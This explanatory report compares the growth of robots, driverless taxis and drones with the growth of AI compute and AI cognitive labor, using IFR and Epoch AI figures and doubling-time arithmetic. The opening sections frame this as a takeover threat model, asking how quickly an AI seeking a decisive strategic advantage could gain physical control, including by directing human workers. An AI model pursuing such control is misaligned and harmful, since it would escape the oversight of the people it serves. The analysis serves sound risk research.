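# Growth of robots, autonomous vehicles and drones compared with growth of AI compute and cognitive labor

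## What is being compared, and how growth rates turn into doubling times

Advanced AI systems run on specialized computer chips, and they can act on the physical world only through people or through machines such as robots, driverless vehicles and drones. The supply of chips is growing much faster than the supply of these machines. About 5 million industrial robots were working in factories worldwide at the end of 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), a press release from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to an estimate in *AI chips*, a page from the research institute Epoch AI.

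Researchers compare the two rates because they want to know how long an AI system that could out-think everyone else, or a state or company controlling one, would take to turn that lead into control over physical things. The answer depends partly on how many machines exist and how fast industry can make more.

### Copying software and building machines

A trained AI model is a set of files. Anyone who has the files and enough free chips can start another copy in minutes, and each copy can work on a different task. A robot arm needs motors, gears, castings, a factory to assemble it and another factory to use it. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research group Forethought presents as a rough note, states that a developer could run millions of copies of a powerful AI system as soon as training ends, while a company with a perfect humanoid robot design would still need years to produce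 millions of robots. Forethought adds that building a complex factory from scratch takes longer than training an AI system from scratch.

The contrast has a limit, because chips also have to be built. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the largest AI computing clusters doubled every nine months, because the number of chips in a leading cluster and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. Hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, and the power needed doubled each year. A developer can therefore copy a model cheaply only as long as there are chips to run the copies on, and adding chips requires large spending on equipment and electricity.

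The comparison is between two manufacturing industries whose products are counted differently. A measure of computing power rises when makers sell more chips or better ones, but IFR's total rises only with the number of robots. A robot from 2025 counts the same as one from 2014, even if the newer machine can see, moves faster and costs half as much. This difference in counting explains some of the gap between 9 percent and 2.5 times. It cannot account for most of it, because the number of chips in leading clusters grew by 60 percent a year.

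### The terms

The physical automation stock is the number of working robots, driverless vehicles and drones at a given date. IFR counts only part of it. *World Robotics 2025*, the federation's statistical yearbook (Müller, 2025), counts a machine as an industrial robot only if it is an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator that moves along at least three axes (three independent directions of sliding or turning) and serves industrial automation. A welding arm qualifies, but the wheeled carts that move shelves around a warehouse usually do not, because they cannot handle objects, and IFR classes them as service robots. If a manufacturer mounts an arm on such a cart, Müller counts the arm as an industrial robot and the cart as a service robot. The 5 million figure excludes driverless taxis and drones. "Actuator" is a looser word for any device that turns a command into physical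 motion, and some writers use it for every machine that an AI could direct.

Compute is the capacity to do the calculations that training and running AI models require. Because chips differ widely in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip that AI companies bought in very large numbers from 2023. In January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Since 15 million H100-equivalents and 5 million robots have no common unit, only their growth rates can be usefully compared.

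AI cognitive labor is the amount of mental work that AI systems can do. It depends on compute, on how efficiently software uses that compute, and on how capable the models are, so it can grow much faster than compute alone. Hardware improvements other than raw speed can also make it grow faster than compute. Epoch AI estimates that over one year the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) grew by a factor of 4.6, while its compute grew by a factor of 2.6. The capacity estimate uses an index that includes memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Growth in compute is therefore a conservative proxy for growth in cognitive labor.

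In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. The holder might be a state, a company or an AI system. A rich country with the best army does not have this advantage if its rivals can still deter or resist it. Forethought warns of something similar, that fast growth of automated industry could give a leading nation a decisive economic and military advantage over the rest of the world.

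### From growth rate to doubling time

Call the yearly growth factor *g*. Growth of 9 percent a year means *g* = 1.09, and growth of 2.5 times a year means *g* = 2.5 (an increase of 150 percent). After *t* years a quantity is *g* to the power *t* times its starting size. The doubling time *T* is the value of *t* at which that power equals 2, and taking logarithms gives

*T* = ln 2 / ln *g*

Dividing ln 2 (0.693) by ln 1.09 (0.0862) gives a doubling time of 8.0 years for the stock of robots. For new compute, dividing ln 2 by ln 2.5 (0.916) gives 0.76 years, or about nine months. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a faster rate, 3.3 times a year since 2022. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* converts that rate to a doubling time of seven months, which matches the formula. The two estimates probably differ because the longer window includes 2023,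 when quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold, by Epoch AI's count, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in use, 2025 | 9% | 8.0 years |
| Industrial robots in use, average 2019–2024 | 11% | 6.6 years |
| Chips in a leading AI supercomputer | 1.6 times | 18 months |
| New AI compute sold, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
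| New AI compute sold, since 2022 (earlier estimate) | 3.3 times | 7 months |

Dividing 70 by the annual percentage growth rate is a popular shortcut for estimating doubling time. It works for robots, giving 7.8 years, but fails for compute, where 70 divided by 150 gives less than six months, which is too short.

A quantity that doubles in *T* years grows by a factor of 2 to the power 1/*T* each year, which allows a check on the robot figures. IFR's president, Jane Heffner, said in 2026 that the number of robots in factories was more than double that of seven years before, which requires average growth of at least 10.4 percent a year. Forethought wrote in 2025 that the latest doubling had taken six years, which requires 12.2 percent. Müller's average of 11 percent a year from 2019 to 2024 fits with these rates. Both are above the 2025 rate of 9 percent, at which the next doubling would take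 eight years, longer than the last one.

### How the robot stock changes in a year

Any stock of machines obeys an accounting identity:

next year's stock = this year's stock − retirements + installations

Müller gives 4,663,698 industrial robots at the end of 2024. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü, whose report on IFR's new yearbook has more precise figures than the press release, reports that factories installed about 603,000 more in 2025 and that the year closed with about 5.08 million. About 187,000 robots must therefore have gone out of service (4.664 million plus 0.603 million, minus 5.08 million). The true number could be about 5,000 higher or lower because the closing stock is rounded.

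The same calculation for 2024 implies about 160,000 retirements. IFR's *Record of 4 Million Robots in Factories Worldwide* (2024) gives a stock of 4,281,585 robots at the end of 2023. Another 542,076 were installed in 2024, but the stock at the end of that year was only 4,663,698.

Robot retirements are estimated rather than counted. Japan's robot association reports its own national stock, but for every other country Müller assumes that a robot works for exactly twelve years. The world stock is therefore close to the total number of robots installed over the past twelve years. Installations from 2014 to 2025 add up to about 5.08 million, which matches the published stock. Retirements in any year roughly equal installations twelve years earlier, and they will keep rising for a while because the robot market was growing in the 2010s. Factories installed about 213,000 robots in 2014, so about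 that many should drop out of the count in 2026.

Robots may last longer or shorter than the assumed twelve years. A pilot study in 2000 suggested that their real service life might be nearer fifteen years, while Müller thinks low-cost robots, which have become more common, may last less than five. If robots lasted fourteen years, those written off in 2024 and 2025 would still be in use, and the stock would be 7 percent larger, at about 5.43 million. That difference is small compared with the gap between 9 percent and 150 percent annual growth.

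By the same identity, doubling the stock in the year after 2025 would require robot makers to deliver 5.08 million additional robots, plus about 0.2 million to replace retired ones. That total of nearly 5.3 million is almost nine times the 603,000 installed in 2025. Multiplying the stock by 2.5 in that year, as fast as new compute has been growing, would require thirteen times the 2025 installations.

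### Stocks and flows

The 9 percent and 2.5 times figures still measure different things. The first is growth in the stock of robots in use, and the second is growth in a flow, the computing power that chip makers sell each quarter. The equivalent flow for robots is yearly installations, which grew 11 percent in 2025, so using flows for both barely changes the comparison.

If a flow grows at a constant rate for long enough, the stock it feeds ends up growing at the same rate. This happens sooner when more of the stock is new. Suppose that sales of compute grow 2.5 times every year and no chip ever wears out. Then 60 percent of all compute is less than a year old, and 84 percent is less than two years old. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, the documentation for its sales database, also states that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever.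 By contrast, robots installed in 2024 and 2025 make up less than a quarter of the robot stock.

This is why a change in sales affects the two stocks at such different speeds. A boom or slump in chip orders shows up in the world's compute within a year or two. Even if robot makers doubled their output overnight, the stock of robots would grow by only about 20 percent in the following year.

### Five years at constant rates

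At 9 percent a year, the robot stock grows from 5.08 million to 7.8 million in five years, or about 1.5 times. A quantity that multiplies by 2.5 each year grows about 98 times over the same period. At 9 percent a year, the robot stock would need 53 years to grow that much.

The five-year result is more sensitive to the assumed yearly rate for compute than for robots. If robots returned to their 11 percent average, their five-year factor would be 1.7 instead of 1.5. For compute, a yearly factor of 2 gives 32 times after five years, and Epoch AI's earlier figure of 3.3 gives about 390, compared with the 98 above. A modest error in the yearly rate therefore changes the compute result by a factor of three or four.

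These calculations show what would happen if current growth rates held, and there are specific reasons to doubt that they will. If the power needs of the world's AI chips doubled every year, as those of the leading supercomputers have done, they would grow from 10 gigawatts in January 2026 to 320 gigawatts five years later, more than sixty times the consumption of New York City. Epoch AI also sees some sign that growth in new compute has slowed further since 2024, though the evidence is not statistically significant and the slowdown may only be a lull before the next generation of chips. The robot rate could change as well, because it reflects what factory owners choose to buy at today's prices, when human engineers have to program and install the robots.

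There are three views on what the gap in these numbers means. The first is that an AI that needed robots, vehicles and drones to win a decisive strategic advantage would have to wait years or decades while industry built them. The second is that automated factories will build more factories and robots fast enough to close the gap within a few years. The third is that an AI could get most of what it wanted by directing human workers and existing equipment, so it would need few machines of its own.

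## How fast the numbers of robots, driverless vehicles and drones are growing

The 9 percent growth figure covers only industrial robots. An AI system could also direct warehouse carts, humanoid robots, driverless taxis and military drones, and the numbers of most of these are growing faster, in some cases many times faster. Several started from a few thousand machines, so a very high growth rate can still mean few added machines.

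### Industrial robots to 2029

IFR expects factories to install 655,000 industrial robots in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, or about 7 percent growth a year. According to Müller, the forecasters consider economic conditions, technical progress and the opinions of leading robot makers, large users and national associations. They forecast 575,000 installations for 2025, according to Inzonex's *State of Industrial Automation & Robotics 2026* (2026), and factories installed about 5 percent more. The extra 28,000 robots add only 0.6 percentage points to a year's growth in the stock of industrial robots.

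The 11 percent rise in installations in 2025 came after several flat years. Factories installed 517,385 robots in 2021, according to IFR's *World Robotics Report* (2022), and the 2024 total was 2 percent below the 2022 record, according to IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025). Installations grew by only about 4 percent a year between 2021 and 2025.

Over the same four years, the stock grew from about 3.5 million to 5.08 million, or nearly 10 percent a year. The stock can grow faster than annual installations because its growth depends on how far installations exceed retirements. In 2025, installations exceeded retirements by about 416,000 robots. If installations had stayed at their 2024 level, the stock would still have grown by 7.6 percent in 2025.

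Retirements will soon catch up somewhat with installations, as the robots that factories bought during the boom of the mid-2010s reach IFR's twelve-year limit. Yearly installations roughly doubled between 2014 and 2018, to about 424,000, so yearly retirements should roughly double between 2026 and 2030. If installations grow steadily between 2026 and 2029, IFR's forecast and these retirements together imply a stock of almost 6.9 million robots at the end of 2029. The stock's yearly growth would slow from 8.7 percent in 2026 to about 7 percent in 2029. Even with the record sales that the industry itself forecasts for every year, the stock would take longer to double than it did last time.

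### What the count includes and leaves out

Nearly all suppliers of industrial robots report their sales to IFR, either directly or through a national association. IFR aims to count installed robots, but it also accepts shipment figures because many suppliers know only what they shipped. Müller notes that a shipped robot may still be in transit, in a warehouse or at the workshop of a system integrator (a company that builds robots into complete production cells). The stock therefore includes some robots that have not started work, but the effect is probably small. If a quarter of the robots shipped in 2025 were not yet in use at the end of the year, the stock would be about 3 percent too high.

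The twelve-year assumption also keeps robots that factories switch off early in the count, which is one reason the stock keeps rising smoothly when demand falls. In Türkiye, installations fell 9 percent in 2025 to 3,194, while the stock rose 7 percent to 30,990, according to The Express Tribune's *Industrial robots working in factories surpass 5M worldwide* (2026). The stock grew because the country still installed many more robots than it had twelve years earlier.

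The exclusions are larger than the timing errors. IFR leaves out machinery that serves a single special machine and is controlled by it. Müller's examples are equipment that loads machine tools, machines that assemble circuit boards, devices that pick up and place finished chips, and automated storage systems. An electronics plant may therefore have few robots by IFR's definition and still run with very little human labor. IFR also excludes manipulators that a person steers remotely. These rules keep the count consistent from year to year, but they also leave out machines that an AI could direct.

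### Nearly all the growth was in China

| Country | Installed in 2024 | Installed in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 295,000 | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | 34,400 | 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 44,500 | 36,200 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,500 | 30,200 | −1% |
| Germany | 27,000 | 24,800 | −8% |
| India | 9,100 | 10,500 | +15% |
| Other countries | 101,000 | 109,000 | +7% |
| World | 542,000 | 603,000 | +11% |

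The 2025 figures and the changes for the six named countries come from IFR. Most of the 2024 figures were calculated from these by division, so they are approximate. Japan's 2024 total comes from The Robot Report, a trade publication.

Worldwide robot installations rose by about 61,000, or 11 percent, in 2025, and China accounted for about 59,000 of that increase. Factories outside China installed roughly 249,000 robots, up less than 1 percent from 247,000 in 2024. Installations fell by about 12,000 in Japan, Germany, Italy and Spain combined. Gains of about 6,700 in the United States, India and Brazil offset a little over half of that decline, and increases in other countries offset the rest. A slump in Chinese investment could wipe out the global growth.

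Robot installations in Brazil rose 38 percent, one of the largest changes, because its car industry tripled its purchases to almost 2,100 robots. IFR thinks Chinese carmakers building plants there were probably responsible. India's installations have grown by an average of 27 percent a year since 2020, but India still buys fewer robots in a year than China buys in two weeks.

China had about 2 million of the world's 4.66 million robots at the end of 2024, or 43 percent, but 59 percent of the robots installed in 2025. The Express Tribune mistakenly reports 59 percent as China's share of all active robots. China will reach that share only if it keeps buying at this pace for years.

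South Korea has 1,066 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, against a world average of 152, according to IFR. The world's stock could grow about sevenfold before reaching South Korea's density, which would take 23 years at 9 percent a year. But South Korea's yearly installations have hovered around 31,000 since 2019, which suggests that demand elsewhere may also level off well before factories run out of work that robots could do, although IFR expects new car plants to lift South Korean demand from 2027.

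### Service robots

IFR counts robots that work outside industrial automation as service robots. Professional service robots, unlike consumer ones, need a trained operator. Suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24 percent more than in 2024, according to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Nearly half of them, 117,500, move goods in warehouses, factories and hospitals or make deliveries. Hospitality and cleaning robots were the next largest groups. IFR counts medical robots separately, and in that category sales of surgical robots rose 57 percent to 8,400.

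These figures are less reliable than those for industrial robots. They come from 238 suppliers, whereas IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) lists 944 producers of service robots worldwide, and IFR does not scale the sample up to the whole industry. The set of suppliers also changes every year, so figures from different editions cannot be joined into one series. For example, IFR's *Sales of Service Robots up 30% Worldwide* (2024) reports more than 205,000 professional robots sold in 2023, while the next edition reports more than 199,000 for 2024 as a 9 percent rise.

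Both statements can be correct, as Müller explains in the yearbook on service robots. Each survey asks every supplier for two years of sales, so the growth rate compares the same suppliers, while the total depends on which suppliers answered. The sound way to measure growth over several years is to compound the yearly rates and ignore the totals. Growth of 30 percent in 2023, 9 percent in 2024 and 24 percent in 2025 averages 21 percent a year.

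Consumer robots, mostly floor cleaners and lawn mowers, outnumber everything else. Suppliers sold almost 34.2 million in 2025. The survey's growth rate is 37 percent, although comparing this total with the 20.1 million in the previous edition would give 70 percent.

### Humanoid robots

Estimates of how many humanoid robots makers sold in 2025 range from 7,000 to 18,000, probably mostly because definitions differ. IFR's 7,000 covers only machines taller than 140 centimeters that buyers intend for commercial or professional work, which leaves out research and entertainment. The market research firm IDC counted about 18,000 of all sizes, according to CGTN's *IDC report* (2026). The largest maker, China's AgiBot, shipped about 5,200 of these, only 1,300 of them full-size. The research firm Omdia put the total at about 13,000, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot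 shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). Another firm, Counterpoint Research, counted 16,000 installations, according to its *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*.

IDC put the growth from 2024 at 508 percent, which implies that makers shipped just under 3,000 humanoids that year. Because the base is so small, the growth rate is very sensitive to the count. Replacing IDC's 18,000 with Omdia's 13,000 would cut the rate to about 340 percent, though a fair comparison would also need Omdia's count for 2024.

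Makers shipped almost four times as many humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). The firm expects shipments of more than 50,000 for the full year, about three times its count for 2025. Morgan Stanley has raised its 2026 forecast for Chinese makers twice, from 14,000 humanoids to 28,000 and then to 50,000, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026).

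Few humanoids do factory work. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data, while 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses. If those shares hold for the whole year, about 9,000 humanoids will go to factories and warehouses in 2026, while factories install about 655,000 industrial robots. According to IFR, most humanoids now in use do specialized jobs and often need a person to control them remotely, which saves labor only if one operator can run several.

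IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts that humanoid robot shipments will pass 510,000 a year by 2030, growing nearly 95 percent a year on average. This would still be a sharp slowdown from growth of about 500 percent in 2025. If makers ship 50,000 in 2026, they would need to increase shipments by an average of 79 percent a year to reach 510,000 in 2030. Even then, they would ship fewer humanoids that year than the industrial robots IFR expects factories to install in 2029.

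### Driverless taxis

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had a little over 1,500 cars in service in May 2025 and about 2,500 in November. At that rate the fleet would multiply by 2.8 in a year, slightly faster than the growth of new AI compute. The increase was about 1,000 cars, and the world's carmakers build around 90 million vehicles a year, so a shortage of cars does not hold back a fleet of this size. Sensors, permits and proving the software safe in each new city are more likely limits.

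The Chinese internet company Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go taxi service, reports its number of rides more often than its number of cars. Its driverless cars gave 3.1 million rides in the third quarter of 2025, 212 percent more than a year earlier. The fleet had passed 1,000 cars in the spring of 2025. Rides can increase without any new cars if each car runs longer hours or spends less time empty between passengers, so the fleet did not necessarily grow by 212 percent.

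### Military drones

According to statements by Vladimir Putin in 2024 and 2025, Russia's armed forces received about 140,000 drones in 2023 and more than 1.5 million in 2024, a more than tenfold increase. Ukraine's defense ministry bought over 1.5 million first-person-view drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. A pilot steers these small aircraft through a video link, usually into a target. Both governments have reasons to exaggerate. China makes most of the world's small civilian drones and many of the parts in Russian and Ukrainian ones, but it publishes no comparable figure for its military output.

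Even heavily discounted, these drone numbers are much larger than yearly sales of industrial robots, but they do not add up to a large stock because soldiers use the drones up. When output is steady, the number of machines in existence equals yearly output multiplied by the average life of a machine in years. If an army receives 1.5 million drones a year and they last an average of one month after delivery, it has about 125,000 at any moment. If factories kept installing robots at the 2025 rate of 603,000 a year and each robot lasted twelve years, the stock would be 7.2 million.

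A tenfold rise in output raises the number of drones on hand about tenfold, and then the stock stops growing unless output rises again. If an army stopped fighting but kept buying drones, its stock would pile up, and within a year it would have 1.5 million, minus those that failed in storage or became obsolete.

### Small bases and large percentages

| Category | Base | Latest value | Growth per year | Stock or flow |
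|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in use (IFR) | 4.66 million (end of 2024) | 5.08 million (end of 2025) | 9% | Stock |
| Industrial robots installed (IFR) | 542,000 (2024) | 603,000 (2025) | 11% | Flow |
| Professional service robots sold (IFR) | about 202,000 (2024, implied) | almost 250,000 (2025) | 24% | Flow |
| Consumer robots sold (IFR) | about 25 million (2024, implied) | 34.2 million (2025) | 37% | Flow |
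| Humanoids shipped (IDC) | about 3,000 (2024, implied) | about 18,000 (2025) | 508% | Flow |
| Humanoids shipped (Counterpoint Research) | 16,000 (2025) | over 50,000 (2026, forecast) | over 210% | Flow |
| Waymo taxis in service | 1,500 (May 2025) | 2,500 (November 2025) | about 180%, from six months' growth | Stock |
| Driverless rides with Baidu | about 1 million (third quarter of 2024) | 3.1 million (third quarter of 2025) | 212% | Flow of rides |
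| Drones received by Russia's forces (Putin) | 140,000 (2023) | over 1.5 million (2024) | about 970% | Flow |
| First-person-view drones bought by Ukraine | over 1.5 million (2024) | about 4.5 million (2025, plan) | about 200% | Flow |

A growth rate is the increase divided by the starting value, so a small starting value inflates the rate, which is known as the base effect. Humanoid shipments rose 508 percent in 2025, an increase of about 15,000 machines. Installations of industrial robots rose 11 percent, but that was an increase of 61,000 machines, about four times as many.

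The growth rate of a combined total is the average of its categories' growth rates, weighted by each category's share of the starting total. Installations of industrial robots, sales of professional service robots and IDC's figure for humanoids together came to about 747,000 in 2024 and 871,000 in 2025, an increase of 17 percent. Industrial robots contributed 8 percentage points of that increase, service robots 6.5, and humanoids only 2 because they made up just 0.4 percent of the 2024 total.

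This sum is slightly wrong because IFR records an industrial arm that works in a hospital or a bar in both its industrial and its service statistics, and some humanoids probably appear among the service robots. A more serious problem is that the machines work for very different lengths of time. A welding arm that runs two shifts a day, about 4,000 hours a year, works 48,000 hours in twelve years. A quadcopter that flies once for twenty minutes works a third of an hour, so it would take 144,000 of them to match one arm. Hours are also a poor measure because they ignore what each machine does. An army may value twenty minutes of flight that destroys a tank far more than a year of welding, and a robotaxi can carry passengers all day but can't pick anything up. Converting everything to money would give a single total, but it would measure what buyers pay today, which may be very different from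 what the machines would be worth to an AI that could run them better.

### Whether "about ten percent" holds

The stock of machines that do paid work in factories, warehouses, hospitals and streets grew by an estimated 11 percent in 2025. This total includes industrial robots, professional service robots, humanoids and a few thousand driverless taxis. IFR reports sales and rental fleets of service robots but not how many are in use, so that number has to be estimated. If professional service robots last five years and their sales have grown 21 percent a year, about 890,000 were in use at the end of 2025, up from about 740,000 a year earlier. If true sales of service robots were twice what IFR's sample reported, the total stock would have grown by 12 percent.

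The growth figure of about ten percent refers to the stock of working machines and excludes household robots and single-use weapons. Yearly output in the same categories grew faster, by about 17 percent. Including the 34 million floor cleaners and similar consumer robots raises output growth to about 36 percent, but that figure almost entirely reflects household appliances. Drones would dominate the total in the same way if they were counted.

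Small categories such as humanoids will matter more as their numbers grow. If IDC's forecast for humanoids is right and none wear out before 2030, about 600,000 would exist at the end of 2029, and makers would add another 510,000 in 2030. If installations of industrial robots kept growing at 7 percent a year, the combined stock of industrial robots and humanoids would grow by about 13 percent in 2030, roughly twice as fast as the stock of industrial robots alone. At that rate, the combined stock would double in a little under six years.

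## How fast AI compute and AI cognitive labor are growing

Robot makers report their sales to IFR, but AI chip makers have no equivalent body to report to, so researchers infer how much compute they sell. Epoch AI does this using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which design the chips that provide most of the world's AI compute. AI cognitive labor is probably growing several times faster than compute, but the evidence for that estimate is much weaker.

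### How Epoch AI estimates chip sales

Nvidia reported revenue from data center computing hardware of $11.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2023, $38.9 billion the next year and $102.3 billion the year after that. It does not regularly publish sales of each model, so Epoch AI estimates how the revenue divides among models, partly from remarks Nvidia makes when it reports earnings, and then uses estimated prices to calculate the number of chips. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 541,000 units of the B300, one of its newest chips, at $43,000 each.

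Epoch AI then converts chips into H100-equivalents. It divides the peak number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second by the H100's peak. Developers now widely use this low-precision arithmetic to run AI models. One B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules, counts as only 0.15, though Epoch AI puts its price at $12,000, nearly half the H100's $25,000. The export rules left Chinese buyers with few alternatives, which partly explains the price. But the H20 also has more memory than the H100, and the conversion doesn't account for memory.

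For most of these estimates, the top of the 90 percent confidence interval is about twice the bottom. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon. Growth rates should be more reliable than totals, because an error that inflates every year's sales by the same proportion does not change the growth rate. The database records deliveries, so it includes some chips that have not yet been installed.

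### Which compute figures are flows and which are stocks

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the amount of AI compute sold each quarter had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch described this as growth in total available computing capacity, but it fitted the trend line to quarterly sales, not to the cumulative total.

In the quarterly data behind that trend line, sales surged from about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 in the last quarter of 2023. Sales in the third quarter of 2025 were 3.9 million, 2.9 times those of a year earlier. Epoch AI's lower estimate of 2.5 times a year, published in October 2026, excludes the 2023 surge.

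| What is growing | Period | Growth per year | Stock or flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute sold per quarter | 2023 | about 6 times | Flow |
| Compute sold per quarter | since 2022 | 3.3 times | Flow |
| Compute sold per quarter | since 2024 | 2.5 times | Flow |
| New compute, full year | 2025 | 2.7 times | Flow |
| All compute sold to date | 2025 | about 3 times | Stock |
| All Nvidia compute (older series) | since 2019 | 2.3 times | Stock |
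| Largest single data center | since August 2024 | 3.3 times | Stock at one site |

The two rows for 2025 come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which puts total sales by the end of that year at about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of those were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The Nvidia series is also from Epoch AI, and the last row converts the seven-month doubling time it found for the record site.

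The stock of AI compute grew faster than annual sales in 2025 because it was still catching up with the surge in sales. According to the January data, the world had about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 6.9 million a year later, more than four times as many. In 2025 the stock roughly tripled. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, the stock will grow to about 2.6 times its size, and the two growth rates will be close from then on.

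### Counting compute in chips, watts and dollars

Compute figures rise when chips improve, but IFR's count doesn't rise when robots improve, so a fair comparison has to separate the number of chips from their quality. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* does this for the largest machines, basing its growth rates on 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they started up between 2019 and early 2025. More chips and faster chips contributed equally to the growth in performance. The leading system in 2019, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had 27,648 AI chips. In March 2025, xAI's Colossus in Tennessee had 200,000, about seven times as many. Its performance was more than fifty times Summit's, so performance per chip was about seven times as high. Colossus's hardware cost about $7 billion, and the system needed 300 megawatts of power.

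The same can be worked out for the whole market from the quarterly data that Epoch AI published in January 2026, which list units, power and cost for each type of chip. Adding up the first three quarters of 2024 and of 2025 gives these results:

| Measure | Leading supercomputers, yearly growth 2019–2025 | All AI chips sold, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 2.5 times | 2.8 times |
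| Electrical power | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| Hardware cost | 1.9 times | 1.8 times |
| Number of chips | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

Chip designers sold about 6.0 million AI chips in the first three quarters of 2024 and 7.7 million in the same quarters of 2025, an increase of 29 percent. The increase is 47 percent without some small, cheap chips that Amazon stopped adding in 2025. Either way, the world's output of chips grew more slowly than the number of chips in the leading supercomputers, so chip counts account for less of the growth in compute than those machines suggest. Chip counts may account for even less of the growth at Google. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined computing power of 2 million H100-equivalents. In the January data, Google received about 780,000 chips a year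 earlier, with a computing power of 0.8 million H100-equivalents. If the two estimates are comparable, the number of chips barely changed while their compute rose 2.5-fold.

Counting chips understates the growth in production, though, because chips are getting bigger. Nvidia's B200 and B300 each join two large pieces of silicon in one package, while the H100 has one. Nvidia's output rose by a quarter between the two periods when counted in packages, but it doubled when counted in pieces of silicon, which is closer to the extra work the factories did. Electrical power and cost also roughly doubled, and they are better measures of how fast the industry is physically expanding.

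The number of industrial robots grew by an average of 11 percent a year from 2019 to 2024, a rate at which it doubles every 6.6 years. AI chips double about every year when measured by total electrical power and every 13 or 14 months when measured by total cost, which is about six times as fast as robots in both cases. The number of AI chips doubles every 1.5 to 2.8 years, two to five times as fast as robots.

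With installations growing 11 percent a year, robot makers would match growth of 2.5 times a year in useful output if each year's robots were about 2.25 times as capable as the previous year's. IFR publishes no measure of quality, so the true improvement is unknown. If robots improved 10 percent a year, which would be respectable for heavy machinery, installed capability would grow 22 percent a year and double every three and a half years.

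### From compute to cognitive labor

AI cognitive labor can grow faster than compute because developers are also improving their software quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought, gives an explicit estimate of the combined effect of compute growth and software improvement. It defines AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers needed to match the contribution of all running AI systems.

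They begin with training, the process that produces a model. The computation used in the largest training runs had grown by a factor of about 4.5 a year since 2010. Better algorithms also cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about 3 a year. Multiplying the two rates gives more than tenfold annual growth in "effective training compute".

Developers can use more efficient training to make a smarter model, or to run a model of the same ability at lower cost. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume for simplicity that they do only the second, and that each doubling of effective training compute roughly halves the cost of running a model of fixed ability. On these assumptions, running a given model gets about 10 times cheaper each year. They check this figure against actual prices. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models read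 and write) in late 2022, and by early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04, a roughly 500-fold drop in less than three years.

Finally, they estimate that the hardware available for running models grows about 2.5 times a year. So

growth in AI research effort = 2.5 (more hardware) × 10 (cheaper running) = 25 times a year

At that rate, the number of AI researchers of a fixed ability would double every eleven weeks. The paper also cites an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic that improvements made after the main training run, such as tool use and better prompting, add another factor of 3. Including these improvements would bring growth to 75-fold a year.

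Human research effort grows about 4 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that AI cognitive labor is growing more than 500 times faster, which comes from dividing its estimated 2,400 percent annual growth by 4 percent. Comparing percentages exaggerates the difference when growth is this fast. Human research effort doubles in about 18 years and AI cognitive labor in an estimated 2.6 months, so by doubling time AI cognitive labor is growing about 80 times faster.

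As with humanoid robots, a low starting base can make growth look more significant than it is. If AI now contributes 1 percent as much research as humans do, growth of 25 times a year raises the combined total by only about 28 percent in the first year. If AI already contributes as much as humans, the total grows 13 times. Getting from 1 percent to equality takes about a year and a half at 25 times a year, and a little over two years at 7.5 times. AI's current contribution therefore matters about as much as its growth rate, and this calculation does not show whether that contribution is 1 percent of the human one, 0.01 percent, or already past parity in some fields.

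### Testing the calculation

The hardware factor of 2.5 still matches Epoch AI's latest estimate for new compute, and is a little below the growth of the compute stock in 2025. The training figure also looks more reliable now. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 11.8 times a year for training runs between 2022 and 2024. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020, with an interval of 4 to 6.

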